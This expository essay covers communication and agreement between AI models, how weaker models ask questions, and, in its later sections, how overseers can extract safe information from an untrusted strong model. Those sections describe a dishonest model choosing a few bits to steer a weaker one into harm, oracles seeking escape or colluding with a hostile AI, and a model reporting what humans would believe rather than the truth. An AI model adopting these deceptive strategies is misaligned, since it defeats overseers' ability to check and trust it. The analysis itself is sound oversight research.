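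Alice and Bob can sometimes agree faster by sharing evidence than by announcing estimates. Aaronson constructs a case in which each announcement settles one disagreement and creates another, so the conversation takes nearly 1/ε² messages. If they instead send some of their evidence, with gradually increasing random noise, one short message from each is enough.

Agreement takes so few bits because it doesn't require Alice and Bob to pool their knowledge. The two agents checking a customer's connector agreed from the start on a 50% chance of a match, although their combined knowledge gave the answer. Aaronson's result covers only how quickly people agree. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes, it leaves open when the agreed estimate will be close to correct.

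The assumptions are also demanding. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice, after hearing this, tells him she puts it at 90%. Under Aaronson's assumptions, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90% on average, because she had already taken his first estimate into account when she gave hers. Most people would expect him to move only a little towards her. If Alice is lying, Bob's trust makes him very easy to mislead.

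Critics of Aumann's theorem have attacked the common prior more than any other assumption. Different language models assign different probabilities to the same text, so they don't share a prior in any obvious sense. Even if Alice and Bob do share a prior, the proof doesn't guarantee that they will agree quickly when the truth is something they both consider almost impossible.

Perfect updating also takes a lot of computation. Aaronson gives a method by which limited reasoners can imitate Bayesians so closely that nobody could tell the difference from their messages. Its running time doesn't depend on how much the reasoners know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). When ε and δ are both 0.25, that expression is 262,144, which makes the computation infeasible. Aaronson acknowledges that the method isn't practical.

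### Calibration in place of perfect rationality

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gets almost the same guarantee from much weaker assumptions. Its example is a doctor working with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day, the model and the doctor take turns predicting the outcome for a new patient until they agree, and then they learn what happened.

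The doctor and the model must both be calibrated, but they don't have to be Bayesians or share a prior. Calibration means, for example, that 70% of the patients given a 70% chance of recovery do recover. Collina and colleagues require a slightly stronger property, conversation calibration. On the days when the doctor said 40% and the model replied 60%, for example, 60% of the patients must recover. The same must hold for every other pair of predictions, in every round, and for the doctor's replies to the model.

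If both sides meet this condition over enough days, their predictions come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days, which is the same limit as Aaronson's. Bayesians with a correct common prior meet the condition automatically. Collina and colleagues also prove that, on the days when the two sides agree in time, their final predictions have a lower squared error than either side's first predictions, and that the guaranteed improvement is larger when the conversation is longer.

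The doctor may find giving numbers unnatural, so in another version the two exchange only the treatment they each think best. They stop when each thinks the other's choice is within ε of the best, on a scale of benefit from 0 to 1. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limit is 100 rounds instead of 1,000. If there are four possible treatments, each message takes two bits, so the whole conversation takes at most 200 bits, half of them sent by the model. The number of rounds does not depend on the number of possible medical outcomes.

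Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to convert any predictive model into one that meets the condition, whoever it is paired with. The converted model uses the original's prediction in the first round and adjusts later predictions based on past conversations and outcomes. A hospital could therefore apply the method to a model whose workings it doesn't understand. The doctor also has to meet the condition, which no algorithm can guarantee.

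The method needs many similar cases with known outcomes. A hospital has those, but someone asking whether a new kind of power station is safe may have only one case and may not learn the outcome for decades. Calibration is also averaged over many days, so a model can be well calibrated and still badly wrong about a few patients.

Calibration also doesn't ensure that the two sides pool what they know. If 70% of patients recover, a doctor and a model that both predict a 70% chance of recovery for every patient are perfectly calibrated and agree immediately, but neither learns anything about the individual patient.

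## Can a weaker model ask the right questions?

In the league puzzle, Bob knows that one of two teams won, so he can always find a question that separates them. The method for the 1,023 programs also starts from a complete list of the cases to settle. A weak model that has made a mistake in a maths problem has no list of possible mistakes, so it has to come up with the possibilities itself, find a question that distinguishes between them, and then use the reply.

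### What a question is worth in Battleship

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025), people and language models played a cooperative version of the board game Battleship. Four ships, each two to five squares long, lie hidden on an eight-by-eight board. The questioner can fire up to 40 shots and ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions. The answerer sees the whole board but sometimes makes mistakes.

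The value of a question is its expected information gain, the average number of bits that the reply gives about the hidden board. Let p be the probability that the true answer is yes, given what the questioner knows, and ε the chance that the answerer gets it wrong. Then

$$\text{gain} = h_2\big(\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p\big) - h_2(\varepsilon)$$

where h₂ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. The first term is the questioner's uncertainty about the reply. The second is the part of that uncertainty that comes only from the answerer's mistakes.

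Suppose the questioner asks whether there is a ship in row C. A computer draws 1,000 boards that fit everything known so far, and 700 of them have a ship there, so p is 0.7. If the answerer is wrong 10% of the time, the chance of hearing "yes" is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.66. The gain is the entropy of the answer minus the entropy due to the answerer's errors, which is 0.925 − 0.469 = 0.456 bits. A question that splits the boards evenly gains 0.531 bits, the most possible with this answerer, so ten questions gain at most about 5.3 bits. A question with the same true answer on every remaining board gains nothing.

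The 42 people in the study gained an average of 0.35 bits of information per question. Llama-4-Scout, a small open model from Meta, averaged 0.24 bits, and 18.5% of its questions yielded no information. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.47 bits.

Grand and colleagues then had each model write up to ten questions per turn, and a program calculated each question's gain and asked the one with the highest. This raised Llama's average to 0.47 bits and almost eliminated its useless questions. OpenAI's older GPT-4o improved from 0.30 to 0.48 bits.

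The better questions barely improved the two weaker models' play. The table gives a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding all the ships with few wasted shots. In the last two columns, a program used the replies to update the probability of each possible board, then fired at the square most likely to hold a ship.

| Model | Own questions, own shots | Best of ten questions, own shots | Own questions, program's shots | Best of ten questions, program's shots |
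|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.367 | 0.393 | 0.685 | 0.741 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.471 | 0.727 | 0.753 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.722 |

A program that asked no questions and always fired at the most likely square scored 0.614, about the same as the people. Llama did much worse, even with nearly 15 well-chosen questions per game, because it didn't use the information in the replies to choose good shots. When a program also decided whether to ask or shoot, Llama beat GPT-5 in 67% of matched games, at about 1% of the cost.

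The same approach worked in Guess Who?, a game in which the player identifies one character from a set. When a program chose both the questions and the final guess, Llama's success rate with 100 characters and eight questions rose from 30% to 72%, and GPT-4o's rose from 62% to 90%. Eight truthful yes-or-no answers can distinguish 256 characters, so eight questions were enough to identify one of 100.

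In both games, a computer can list the possible answers and test every question against them. Nobody can do that for a maths problem that Haiku has misunderstood, because the list would need to contain the correct approach, which Haiku lacks.

### Working out what is missing

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which facts they need, using puzzles with a known set of facts missing. In a simple example, the model must identify an animal that can swim and is either a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. It can ask whether the animal has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. A "yes" about gills would identify the shark, but after a "no" the model would need to ask more.

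In logic puzzles, the models almost always noticed that something was missing but underestimated how much. When a puzzle lacked two facts, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. No model picked exactly the right facts in more than 40% of the puzzles that lacked two, or in more than 20% of those that lacked three. Telling the models how many facts they needed helped only modestly.

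The models solved the logic puzzles when they were given the missing facts, so they had failed there because they didn't ask for those facts. But when Huang and colleagues gave different models the same finished transcript from a version of Twenty Questions, some identified the object much more reliably than others. Like Llama in Battleship, some models failed to combine the useful replies they had.

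In the logic puzzles and in similar puzzles about genes, models often learned more of what they needed when they spread the same number of questions over several turns. Haiku may therefore have learned less by writing all ten of its questions in one batch. But on a set of school maths problems, asking one question at a time often led models to stop too early and guess.

A poor first question did little lasting harm if the second was good. In the logic puzzles, 12 of 14 models then obtained enough information nearly as often as after a good first question (within five percentage points). This comparison includes only runs where the model corrected itself immediately, so it doesn't show how often models recover from a bad start.

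### Rediscovering the idea of a research paper

In most of those puzzles, the model chose from a list of facts it could ask about, but the RE-SEARCH game provides no such list. Gao and colleagues used 200 papers from ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, each of which proposes a new method. The questioner sees only the research problem and has to work out the method by asking up to 100 questions.

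One of the problems is how to steer a molecule-generating model towards large ring-shaped molecules when there is little data. The paper's solution uses persistent homology, a mathematical method for detecting loops and holes in a shape. A questioner that never asks about topology can receive many truthful answers without getting close to this solution.

The answerer, Google's open model Gemma-4-31B, reads the whole paper and replies "yes", "no" or "unknown". In a check of 795 replies, it agreed with human labels 94% of the time and swapped "yes" and "no" in 1.1% of cases. After every ten questions, the questioner writes down its best guess, and three models later score these guesses from 1 to 10. A guess scores 5 if it identifies the right general kind of method and gets some details right but has important gaps or errors.

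Six models played three games per paper. Their scores rose by 1.3 to 3.2 points over the first ten questions, and by only 0.2 to 0.8 over the next twenty. Over the last 70 questions, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 gained almost nothing, Gemma and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved slowly, and only GPT-5.4 kept improving steadily.

Games that started badly usually stayed behind. For each of four models, the researchers took its best and worst game on every paper, cut both off after 30 questions and had the model continue each one three times. The better start was still ahead after 100 questions on 73% to 79% of the papers. For GPT-OSS, the average gap was 2.56 points at question 30 and 2.54 at the end. GPT-5.4 wasn't in this test and may recover better from a poor start.

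Gao and colleagues used only machine-learning papers, and they left out newer models because those might have been trained on the papers. Language models did all the scoring. As a check, human annotators judged which guess in each of 498 pairs was closer, or whether the two were tied, and the scores matched the majority judgment 91.2% of the time.

### Why the weaker models stall

Weaker models may score lower because they know fewer methods. To test this, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS each listed 30 possible solutions to each of 100 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 2.54 points higher than GPT-OSS in the game on those problems. On the 24 problems where both lists contained the core idea, it still scored 2.28 points higher, so knowing more methods explains only about a tenth of the gap.

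Five truthful yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one item on a list of 30. GPT-OSS had 100 questions and could produce the core idea when asked for a list, but it finished far behind. Part of the score depends on details beyond the core idea, and a model that can list an idea may not think of it during the game. Still, GPT-OSS could have done better by first listing its candidates and then choosing questions to separate them.

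In another test, GPT-5.4, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS each proposed a question in every round, and one model chose which to ask. After 30 rounds, the score was between 5.19 and 5.34, whichever model did the choosing. Each of the three weaker models scored more than a point higher than when it played alone. GPT-OSS chose GPT-5.4's question 34% of the time and its own 30% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying the strongest model.

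| Who proposed the questions | Who chose | Score after 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, one per round | no choice | 4.16 |
| GPT-OSS, four per round | GPT-OSS | 4.57 |
| Four models | random choice | 4.43 |
| Four models | GPT-OSS | 5.20 |
| Four models | GPT-5.4 | 5.19 |
| GPT-5.4, one per round | no choice | 5.78 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that weaker models can judge good questions but struggle to produce them. Weaker models did choose questions about as well as GPT-5.4, but that doesn't mean any of the models chooses well. GPT-5.4 scored 5.78 alone and only 5.19 when it chose from a pool that always included its own question. It could have matched its score alone by picking its own question every time, so its choices seem to have lowered its score. Better judgement might therefore help even the strongest model.

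The researchers also gave the questioner a survey of 20 to 42 possible approaches to the problem. One version of the survey named the paper's core idea, and another replaced it with a similar technique the paper doesn't use. Naming the idea raised DeepSeek's final score by 1.25 points and GPT-OSS's by 1.08, but GPT-5.4's by only 0.16.

The models asked about the right idea in 67% to 89% of games, typically within the first three to six questions, and about the substitute in only 29% to 52%. They seem to have recognised that the right idea suited the problem before they had many replies to guide them. They didn't find it by working through the survey in order.

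The order of the questions suggests that DeepSeek and Qwen also stalled because they pursued few lines of inquiry, only about five per game. In one game, DeepSeek learned that a paper used statistics of a model's weights to set certain scales. It then asked dozens of questions to guess which statistic, without checking whether the main idea was something else. Haiku made a similar mistake when it checked every step of a solution whose set-up was wrong.

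GPT-OSS, by contrast, opened about 14 lines of inquiry per game and changed direction more often after a "yes" than after a "no". The three stronger models opened seven or eight, and across all the games, scores were highest in games with about eight. This doesn't prove that opening about eight lines improves scores, because a questioner that finds the right approach early has less reason to open new ones.

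### What the missing ideas cost in bits

Priced Guidance, the multiple-choice method from Wen and colleagues, measures in bits what a questioner can't think of. An answer counts for more bits the less likely the questioner thought it was. Another model, which has a summary of the paper, picks the answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 needed an average of 72 bits per paper for the 74 papers whose ideas it recovered.

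About 12 of those bits located the research field in a fixed tree of 3,035 topics, and another 3.5 identified the type of contribution. Opus used almost 44 bits, or 61% of the total, to find keywords missing from its draft of the idea. It listed candidate phrases, and if none was right, it could guess the first two letters of the missing one. Opus needed these letter hints for a fifth of the keywords, which accounted for 45% of the keyword bits. As in RE-SEARCH, much of the difficulty came from ideas the questioner hadn't thought of.

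One of the papers, SkillNet, describes a shared library of skills for AI agents. A questioner using Claude Fable 5 had found the field after 11.9 bits and the idea of a reusable skill library after 32.8 bits. At 62 bits, it learned that the library is organised by an ontology, a map of how the skills relate. Its next submission, which brought the total to 64.1 bits, was accurate enough to pass.

The number of bits needed depends on the probabilities the model reports, which may not match what it would do. Suppose a model would choose the right answer 90% of the time but gives it a probability of only 50%. The answer then takes 1 bit instead of 0.15. Over 20 such questions, the total is 20 bits instead of 3, although the model's ideas are just as good. Gao and colleagues point out that the result therefore reflects how a model reports probabilities as well as how it generates ideas.

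The limit on unaided success holds even if the model reports its probabilities poorly, because the unaided version draws its answers from those same stated probabilities. But the limit applies only to that procedure. A model might find the idea much more or less often if someone simply asked it for research ideas.

Training can considerably reduce the number of bits a weaker model needs. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two versions of an open model, share the same initial training on text but differ in their later training. On 40 papers, the median number of bits needed to find the general direction of an idea fell from 100.6 with GLM-5.2 to 53.4 with GLM-5.3. Rinberg and colleagues suggest training weak models specifically to ask questions, either by using transcripts of successful exchanges or by rewarding the models when they recover a problem.

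### Letting the strong model propose questions

If the weaker model asks poor questions, the stronger model could also write them itself. When Opus wrote the questions, Haiku solved more programming problems, but the questions took many more bits than the answers and could reveal part of the solution.

GPT-5.4 hadn't read the paper, so its questions in the shared pool couldn't reveal anything about the hidden method beyond what the problem and the earlier replies already contained. The limit on mutual information therefore still holds. But the questions could pass on general knowledge that a weaker model would not have used by itself.

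Someone still has to send those questions if GPT-5.4 runs elsewhere. At 1.4 bits per token, a 25-token question takes about 35 bits, and thirty of them take about 1,000. The thirty replies take at most 48 bits in total, even with "unknown" as an option. A user could avoid sending the questions by running several different open models locally and pooling what they ask. Nobody has shown how well that works, since every mixed pool in the experiment included GPT-5.4.

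A survey written by someone who knows the solution can hide even more information. A questioner that knows the idea is one of 42 approaches needs at most 5.4 bits to identify it. In Priced Guidance, the best single model typically needed about 70 bits to reach a paper's idea. If reaching the idea here also took 70 bits without the survey, the survey would have supplied about 65 of them before the first question. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different papers and the survey named only a general technique, not the full idea. A list also gives away less if the reader doesn't know that it contains the answer, and Gao and colleagues didn't tell the questioners whether it did.

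The weak model can keep this hidden information out by writing several questions itself and letting the strong model choose which one to answer. With eight questions, the choice takes three bits and the reply takes one, so ten bits allow only two questions instead of ten. The choice can be more informative than the reply. If Opus picks "Did I set up the equation correctly?", Haiku can guess where its mistake is before it gets an answer. This would help with a wrong set-up only if Haiku included a question about it.

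Wen and colleagues count the bits in such choices the same way as in answers. In their simplified example, the guide picks a type of question that the questioner gave a 60% chance, then an answer with a 25% chance. Together these choices total 2.74 bits.

### Letting the strong model pick from a list

The weak model can also write N candidate solutions instead of asking questions, and let the strong model pick one. Sending the choice takes log₂ N bits, and if the weak model wrote the list without help, the choice can't convey more information than that.

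This method comes close to the best that any message of the same length could do. Suppose each candidate is right with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is right is

$$1 - (1 - q)^N$$

If q is 5%, a list of 16 candidates has a 56% chance of containing a right one, and choosing from it takes four bits. With 64 candidates and six bits, the chance is 96%. If q is only 1 in 10,000, a list of 1,024 candidates has a 9.7% chance, and choosing from it takes ten bits. By the coin-flip argument, ten bits can raise a chance of 1 in 10,000 to at most 10.2%, so the list gets close to the maximum.

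This efficiency requires a lot of computation, because the weak model has to write 1,024 full solutions. As with the questions, the strong model needs an exact copy of the list. The calculation also assumes that the candidates are independent, but a model that misreads a problem may misread it the same way every time.

In Priced Guidance, a questioner can submit several candidate ideas at once, and the number of bits counted depends on the share of its probability that it put on the ones that pass. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested on 40 papers. When an idea only had to have the right general direction, the median fell from 63.7 bits with one idea at a time to 53.1 with eight. Choosing among eight equally likely ideas takes three bits, much less than this 10.6-bit reduction.

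The saving disappeared when the idea also had to include the central mechanism, with medians of 75.3 and 74.9 bits. But this wasn't a full test of longer lists, because if none of the eight ideas passed at that stage, Astra had to submit ideas one at a time from then on.

Candidates from different models seem to help more than extra candidates from the same model. When Wen and colleagues combined Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Astra, the median number of bits needed to convey a paper's central idea fell to 55.8, including the bits that specify which model to use. This was 14 bits below the best single model. Combining two runs of Opus 5 on a different set of papers saved only about 2 bits. In RE-SEARCH, GPT-OSS gained 0.4 points by choosing from four of its own questions and 1.0 by choosing from four models' questions.

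## What can an overseer safely take from one model it does not trust?

Opus sometimes gave Haiku false replies in their exchanges, but nobody had set it up to mislead Haiku. An overseer can't always count on that, because a model that has learned the wrong goal, or that someone has tampered with, could choose every answer to cause harm.

### Ten bits from a dishonest model

The coin-flip bound also holds when the strong model's replies are dishonest. If a bad output has probability p when coin flips replace the model's k one-bit replies, the actual replies can raise that probability to at most 2^k × p.

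For example, Haiku might write a program with the help of ten yes-or-no answers from Opus. If the answers were coin flips, one program in ten million would contain a particular security hole. A dishonest Opus could raise that to at most about one in 10,000. But the limit offers no protection if Haiku would leave the same hole in one program in 500 even with coin-flip answers.

The limit is most useful against long, specific outputs. A 300-token message in Opus's own words takes about 420 bits to send, since chat text compresses to 1.4 bits per token. Haiku would write that exact message by chance about once in 2^420 tries, and ten chosen bits improve the odds only to once in 2^410. Ten bits are therefore too few to dictate a new plan to Haiku, but they can easily switch it between plans it might have written anyway, and the plan they select may be disastrous.

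The protection weakens over many exchanges. After m exchanges of k bits each, the factor is 2^(mk), so 42 ten-bit exchanges are enough to send the 420-bit message if something stores the outputs and combines them. Even if the exchanges are unconnected, a dishonest model with a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding in each has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 exchanges. It could also answer honestly until Haiku is close to making the mistake by itself.

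In practice, p is hard to measure. To be 95% sure that the security hole appears in fewer than one program in ten million, a user would have to generate about 30 million programs with coin-flip answers and find the hole in none of them. That requires a reliable way to recognise the hole, and a user who has one can just reject the programs that contain it.

### An oracle with a short list of answers

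In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which has to pick its answer from a short list. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest reward for escaping human control, and that at least one of the messages it could write would lead to its release. The designers therefore put only safe answers on the list. If they think no message under a certain length could be dangerous, they can allow every message under that length. In the extreme case, the oracle can answer only yes or no.

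One of the paper's examples is a list of companies, from which the oracle picks the share that will do best over the next week. After the week, the oracle gets a reward of

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of its pick. The best share earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The reward has to be episodic, meaning that the oracle cares only about the current question. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each safe but dangerous together.

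The same problem arises with several oracles. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend splitting a task into small questions and verifying each answer before asking the next question.

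The proposal depends on knowing which answers are safe, and nobody knows how short a dangerous message can be. An answer can also do harm through what people do with it. In *Contest* (2019), a public call for good questions to ask oracles, one commenter described an oracle choosing among several courses of action just before a hostile AI emerges. If one action would stop the hostile AI, and that AI would give the oracle its maximum reward, the oracle will recommend a different action. A few bits are then enough to cause the disaster, even though every answer on the list looks harmless.

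An oracle can also make its own answers come true, and *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains that scoring an oracle on accuracy rewards it for this. In a simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a prediction, plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicts. If the oracle predicts 10.5, a company that would have made 6 makes 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, so the prediction is accurate only because the oracle announced it.

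Their second design, the counterfactual oracle, avoids this without limiting the length of the answer. Occasionally, a computer hides the answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. For the company above, it would predict 6, the result if nobody saw the prediction. When people did see it, the company would make 7.8. In the experiment, a small neural network learned to predict the hidden cases almost perfectly but stayed wrong about the public ones.

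Both designs assume that the oracle pursues exactly the reward its designers chose. Training doesn't guarantee that, and an oracle that cared about anything beyond the current question could use its answers to get it.

### Twenty Questions with a liar

An overseer can reduce random errors by asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer. If each reply is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three replies is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five 0.9%. A language model's errors are often not independent, so repetition helps less. Deliberate lies are harder to deal with, because a lying model can choose which questions to lie about.

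The mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam each posed a version of Twenty Questions in which the answerer may lie a limited number of times. In Ulam's version, the questioner must find a number between one and a million when one answer may be false. Asking each of the 20 questions twice, and a third time if the answers differ, takes up to 41 questions, but the best strategy needs only 25. The questioner keeps as candidates all numbers that contradict at most one answer so far, and chooses questions that divide them efficiently.

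A count shows why 24 questions are too few. For any given number, the answerer can tell the truth throughout or lie on one of the q questions, which makes q + 1 possible sequences of replies. Two different numbers can't share a sequence, or the questioner couldn't tell them apart. There are only 2^q sequences in total, so N numbers and up to e lies require

$$N \sum_{i=0}^{e} \binom{q}{i} \le 2^q$$

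Identifying one number among a million with 24 yes-or-no questions, when one answer may be a lie, would need 25 million different answer sequences, but only about 16.8 million exist. For ten questions, the formula allows at most 1,024 candidates with no lies, 93 with one lie, 18 with two and 5 with three. Ten answers therefore carry less than 2.4 bits if three of them may be lies.

The number of lies a questioner can tolerate also depends on when the answerer sees the questions. Joel Spencer and Peter Winkler proved in 1992 that a questioner who asks one question at a time can succeed if fewer than a third of the answers are lies. If the answerer sees every question before replying, the limit drops to a quarter. Haiku's ten questions arrived in one batch, which favors a liar.

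All of these strategies need a limit on the number of lies. Without one, a model can answer every question as if a false solution were correct. On the AIME problem whose answer is 738, it could reply as if the answer were 739, and its replies would match those of an honest model on a problem whose answer really was 739. Repeating or rephrasing the questions only produces more replies consistent with 739. To catch the lie, the overseer needs evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as its own calculation that 18 × 41 = 738.

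### What the model knows and what the overseer would believe

A model can mislead an overseer in this consistent way even if nobody trained it to deceive. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it knows even when the overseer would believe a different answer.

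Their main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, so the footage looks normal. The system predicted this, so its internal calculations represent the theft. If the overseer asks whether the diamond is still there, the honest answer is "no", which takes one bit.

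The overseer could train the system to answer such questions on cases where people know the truth, but two rules would fit all of those cases equally well. The system could translate its internal representation into an honest answer, or it could work out what a person watching the footage would conclude and say that. The rules give different answers only where a person would be wrong, and the training set has no correct labels for those cases.

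Asking the system more questions doesn't reveal which rule it learned. If it learned to predict a person's conclusions, its answers about the lock, the alarm and the diamond will all fit the footage. Christiano and colleagues considered favouring simpler or faster rules, since imitating a person's reasoning might take extra work. But if the system represents the world very differently from people, the honest translation could be the more complicated rule. They found a possible counterexample to each training method they considered.

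### How few bits can prove a claim?

An overseer can ask a model for proof of a claim instead of an honest report. Complexity theory studies this as an exchange between a prover, who makes the claim and may be dishonest, and a verifier with limited computing power. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the standard conditions. Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true claim with probability at least 1 − ε_c. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever strategy the prover uses. The two error rates, ε_c and ε_s, must add up to less than 1.

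A few bits can be enough to check a claim from a model the overseer does not trust. Suppose a prover claims that two balls are different colours, but they look the same to a colour-blind verifier. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The prover can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and then has one chance in 1,024 of being right ten times in a row.

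Unlike Opus's ten answers to Haiku, these ten carry no information in Shannon's sense if the claim is true, because the verifier already knows the right reply to each question. She learns only that the prover could give those replies. Mathematicians use the same method to prove that two networks have different structures. The verifier picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was.

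Few claims have such short proofs. *On the Complexity of Interactive Proofs with Bounded Communication* (Goldreich and Håstad, 1997) proves that if the prover and verifier send c(n) bits in total for a problem of length n, a computer with access to random numbers can solve the problem without the prover. The time this takes is exponential in at most a constant multiple of c(n) + log n. There are at most 2^c(n) possible conversations, and the computer can estimate how often the verifier would accept if the prover always chose the best reply. The 1,024 runs that can replace ten answers work in a similar way. If c(n) grows no faster than log n, the verifier could have solved the problem alone in a reasonable time.

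This theorem does not rule out the proof about the two networks, because the verifier's messages are long. Goldreich and Håstad have a related result that counts only the prover's bits, but it requires public coins, so the prover sees all of the verifier's random choices. The time is then exponential in O(c(n) log c(n) + log n). The colour-blind verifier's coin must stay hidden, because a prover who saw it could answer correctly even if the two balls were identical.

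*On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* (Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2002) counts only the bits the prover sends and lets the verifier keep its coin flips secret. If a prover can prove the "yes" cases of a problem by sending b bits, then the "no" cases have an interactive proof with a fixed number of rounds, whose complexity depends only exponentially on b. The bound is much better when b is 1, or when an honest prover always convinces the verifier of a "yes" case.

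A prover can show that a school timetable without clashes exists by sending the timetable, which anyone can check quickly. Nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that no such timetable exists, and most researchers think there isn't one. Goldreich and colleagues showed that if a prover could always prove that a timetable exists using far fewer bits than the timetable takes, there would also be unexpectedly short proofs that one doesn't exist. They therefore regard their result as evidence, not proof, that provers can't use far fewer bits than a full solution takes on NP-complete problems, a large class of hard problems that includes this one.

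Whether the two networks have the same structure or different ones, a short proof exists. If they have the same structure, the proof is a list that matches each point in one network to a point in the other.

These theorems describe how the resources a proof requires grow with the size of the problem, so they don't rule out a ten-bit proof of one particular claim. But they suggest that an overseer can't expect ten bits to prove whatever a strong model knows.

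### Short proofs that rely on cryptography

Proofs can be much shorter if they only have to stop provers with limited computing power from cheating. Computer scientists call such proofs "arguments". Goldreich (2003), commenting on his paper with Håstad, writes that interactive proofs are unlikely to be as efficient as arguments.

In 1992 Joe Kilian showed how to build a short argument from a long proof. The prover first rewrites the proof in a special format in which any error shows up in many places, so a verifier who reads a few random positions will probably find it. The prover then combines pieces of this text in pairs with a hash function, which turns any input into a short string, and repeats this on the results until one string is left. The prover sends that string, which might be 256 bits long, instead of the text.

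The verifier then picks random positions. For each one, the prover sends the contents and the neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the final string. A text with a billion positions needs about 30 hashes per position, or 7,680 bits, so checking 100 positions takes about 96 kilobytes. That is a small fraction of the size of a huge proof, but far more than ten bits. Silvio Micali later removed the back-and-forth by using a hash function to choose the positions.

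The method assumes that the prover can't find two texts with the same hash. Otherwise, it could wait to see which positions the verifier picked and then reveal whichever text suited those positions. An overseer who uses such an argument against a much stronger model therefore relies on the model being unable to break the cryptography. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) question whether that is wise. They cite recent AI-discovered results against a standard assumption about how long hard logic problems take to solve, and a faster algorithm for the problem whose difficulty keeps elliptic-curve cryptography secure.

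### Checking a sample of the work

Most of these methods also require a task with an exact mathematical definition. Many tasks for AI systems depend on human judgement or on a large database, which no formula describes. Complexity theorists also call such a source of answers an oracle, but the overseer trusts it, unlike Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracles. To avoid confusion, the rest of this section uses "look-up" to mean one question to the trusted person or database.

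An overseer can have two models argue against each other, but that assumes one of them is truthful and able to expose the other. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for proofs that need only one untrusted model. Earlier work by others had shown that some tasks have no such proof, because if the result depends on every look-up being right, the verifier has to repeat them all.

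Chen and colleagues therefore study robust tasks, in which the result stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the answers change. Suppose a model reviews a very long contract by combining 100,000 human judgements about its passages, and the verdict can survive errors in 1% of them. The exchange then works roughly like this:

1. The model does the whole calculation and records each look-up with its answer.
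2. It sends checksums, short strings calculated from the records, which limit its ability to change them later.
3. It proves interactively that these answers lead to the claimed verdict. The verifier needs to see only a few of the records.
4. The model sends those records, and the verifier asks the trusted person the same questions to check the answers.
5. The model also proves that it asked the right questions. If some questions depended on earlier answers, the verifier repeats the process for each level.

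If the verdict is wrong but follows from the recorded answers, more than 1,000 of those answers must be false. In a simplified version where the verifier samples recorded answers at random, a verifier using 300 human judgements would miss all the false ones less than 5% of the time, and one using 500 would miss them all less than 1% of the time.

Robustness is a strong requirement. Chen and colleagues consider it natural, because people make mistakes and a verdict that depends on a single judgement isn't very meaningful. But one judgement out of 100,000 can decide the result when an overseer wants to know whether a contract contains even one harmful clause. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority. This helps with honest mistakes, but a dishonest model can choose which records to falsify, and with three people per clause it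 needs to change only two answers out of 300,000.

Another version drops the robustness requirement and needs only one look-up, but the database must be written as a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so a false one is very likely to fail at a random point. A standard method converts any database into this form. It isn't clear how to do the same for a person's judgement, since most points on the polynomial don't correspond to any question a person could answer.

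Guan and colleagues reduce the verifier's work by letting it rewind the model, which it couldn't do with a human witness. The verifier can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different one. In their protocol, the model calculates a long encoded record of its work but doesn't send it. To read a position in the record, the verifier returns the model to its state just after it produced the record and asks for that position alone. The model can't adjust its reply to fit the other questions, so the verifier can treat the replies as readings from a fixed text. Kilian used a hash function for the same purpose.

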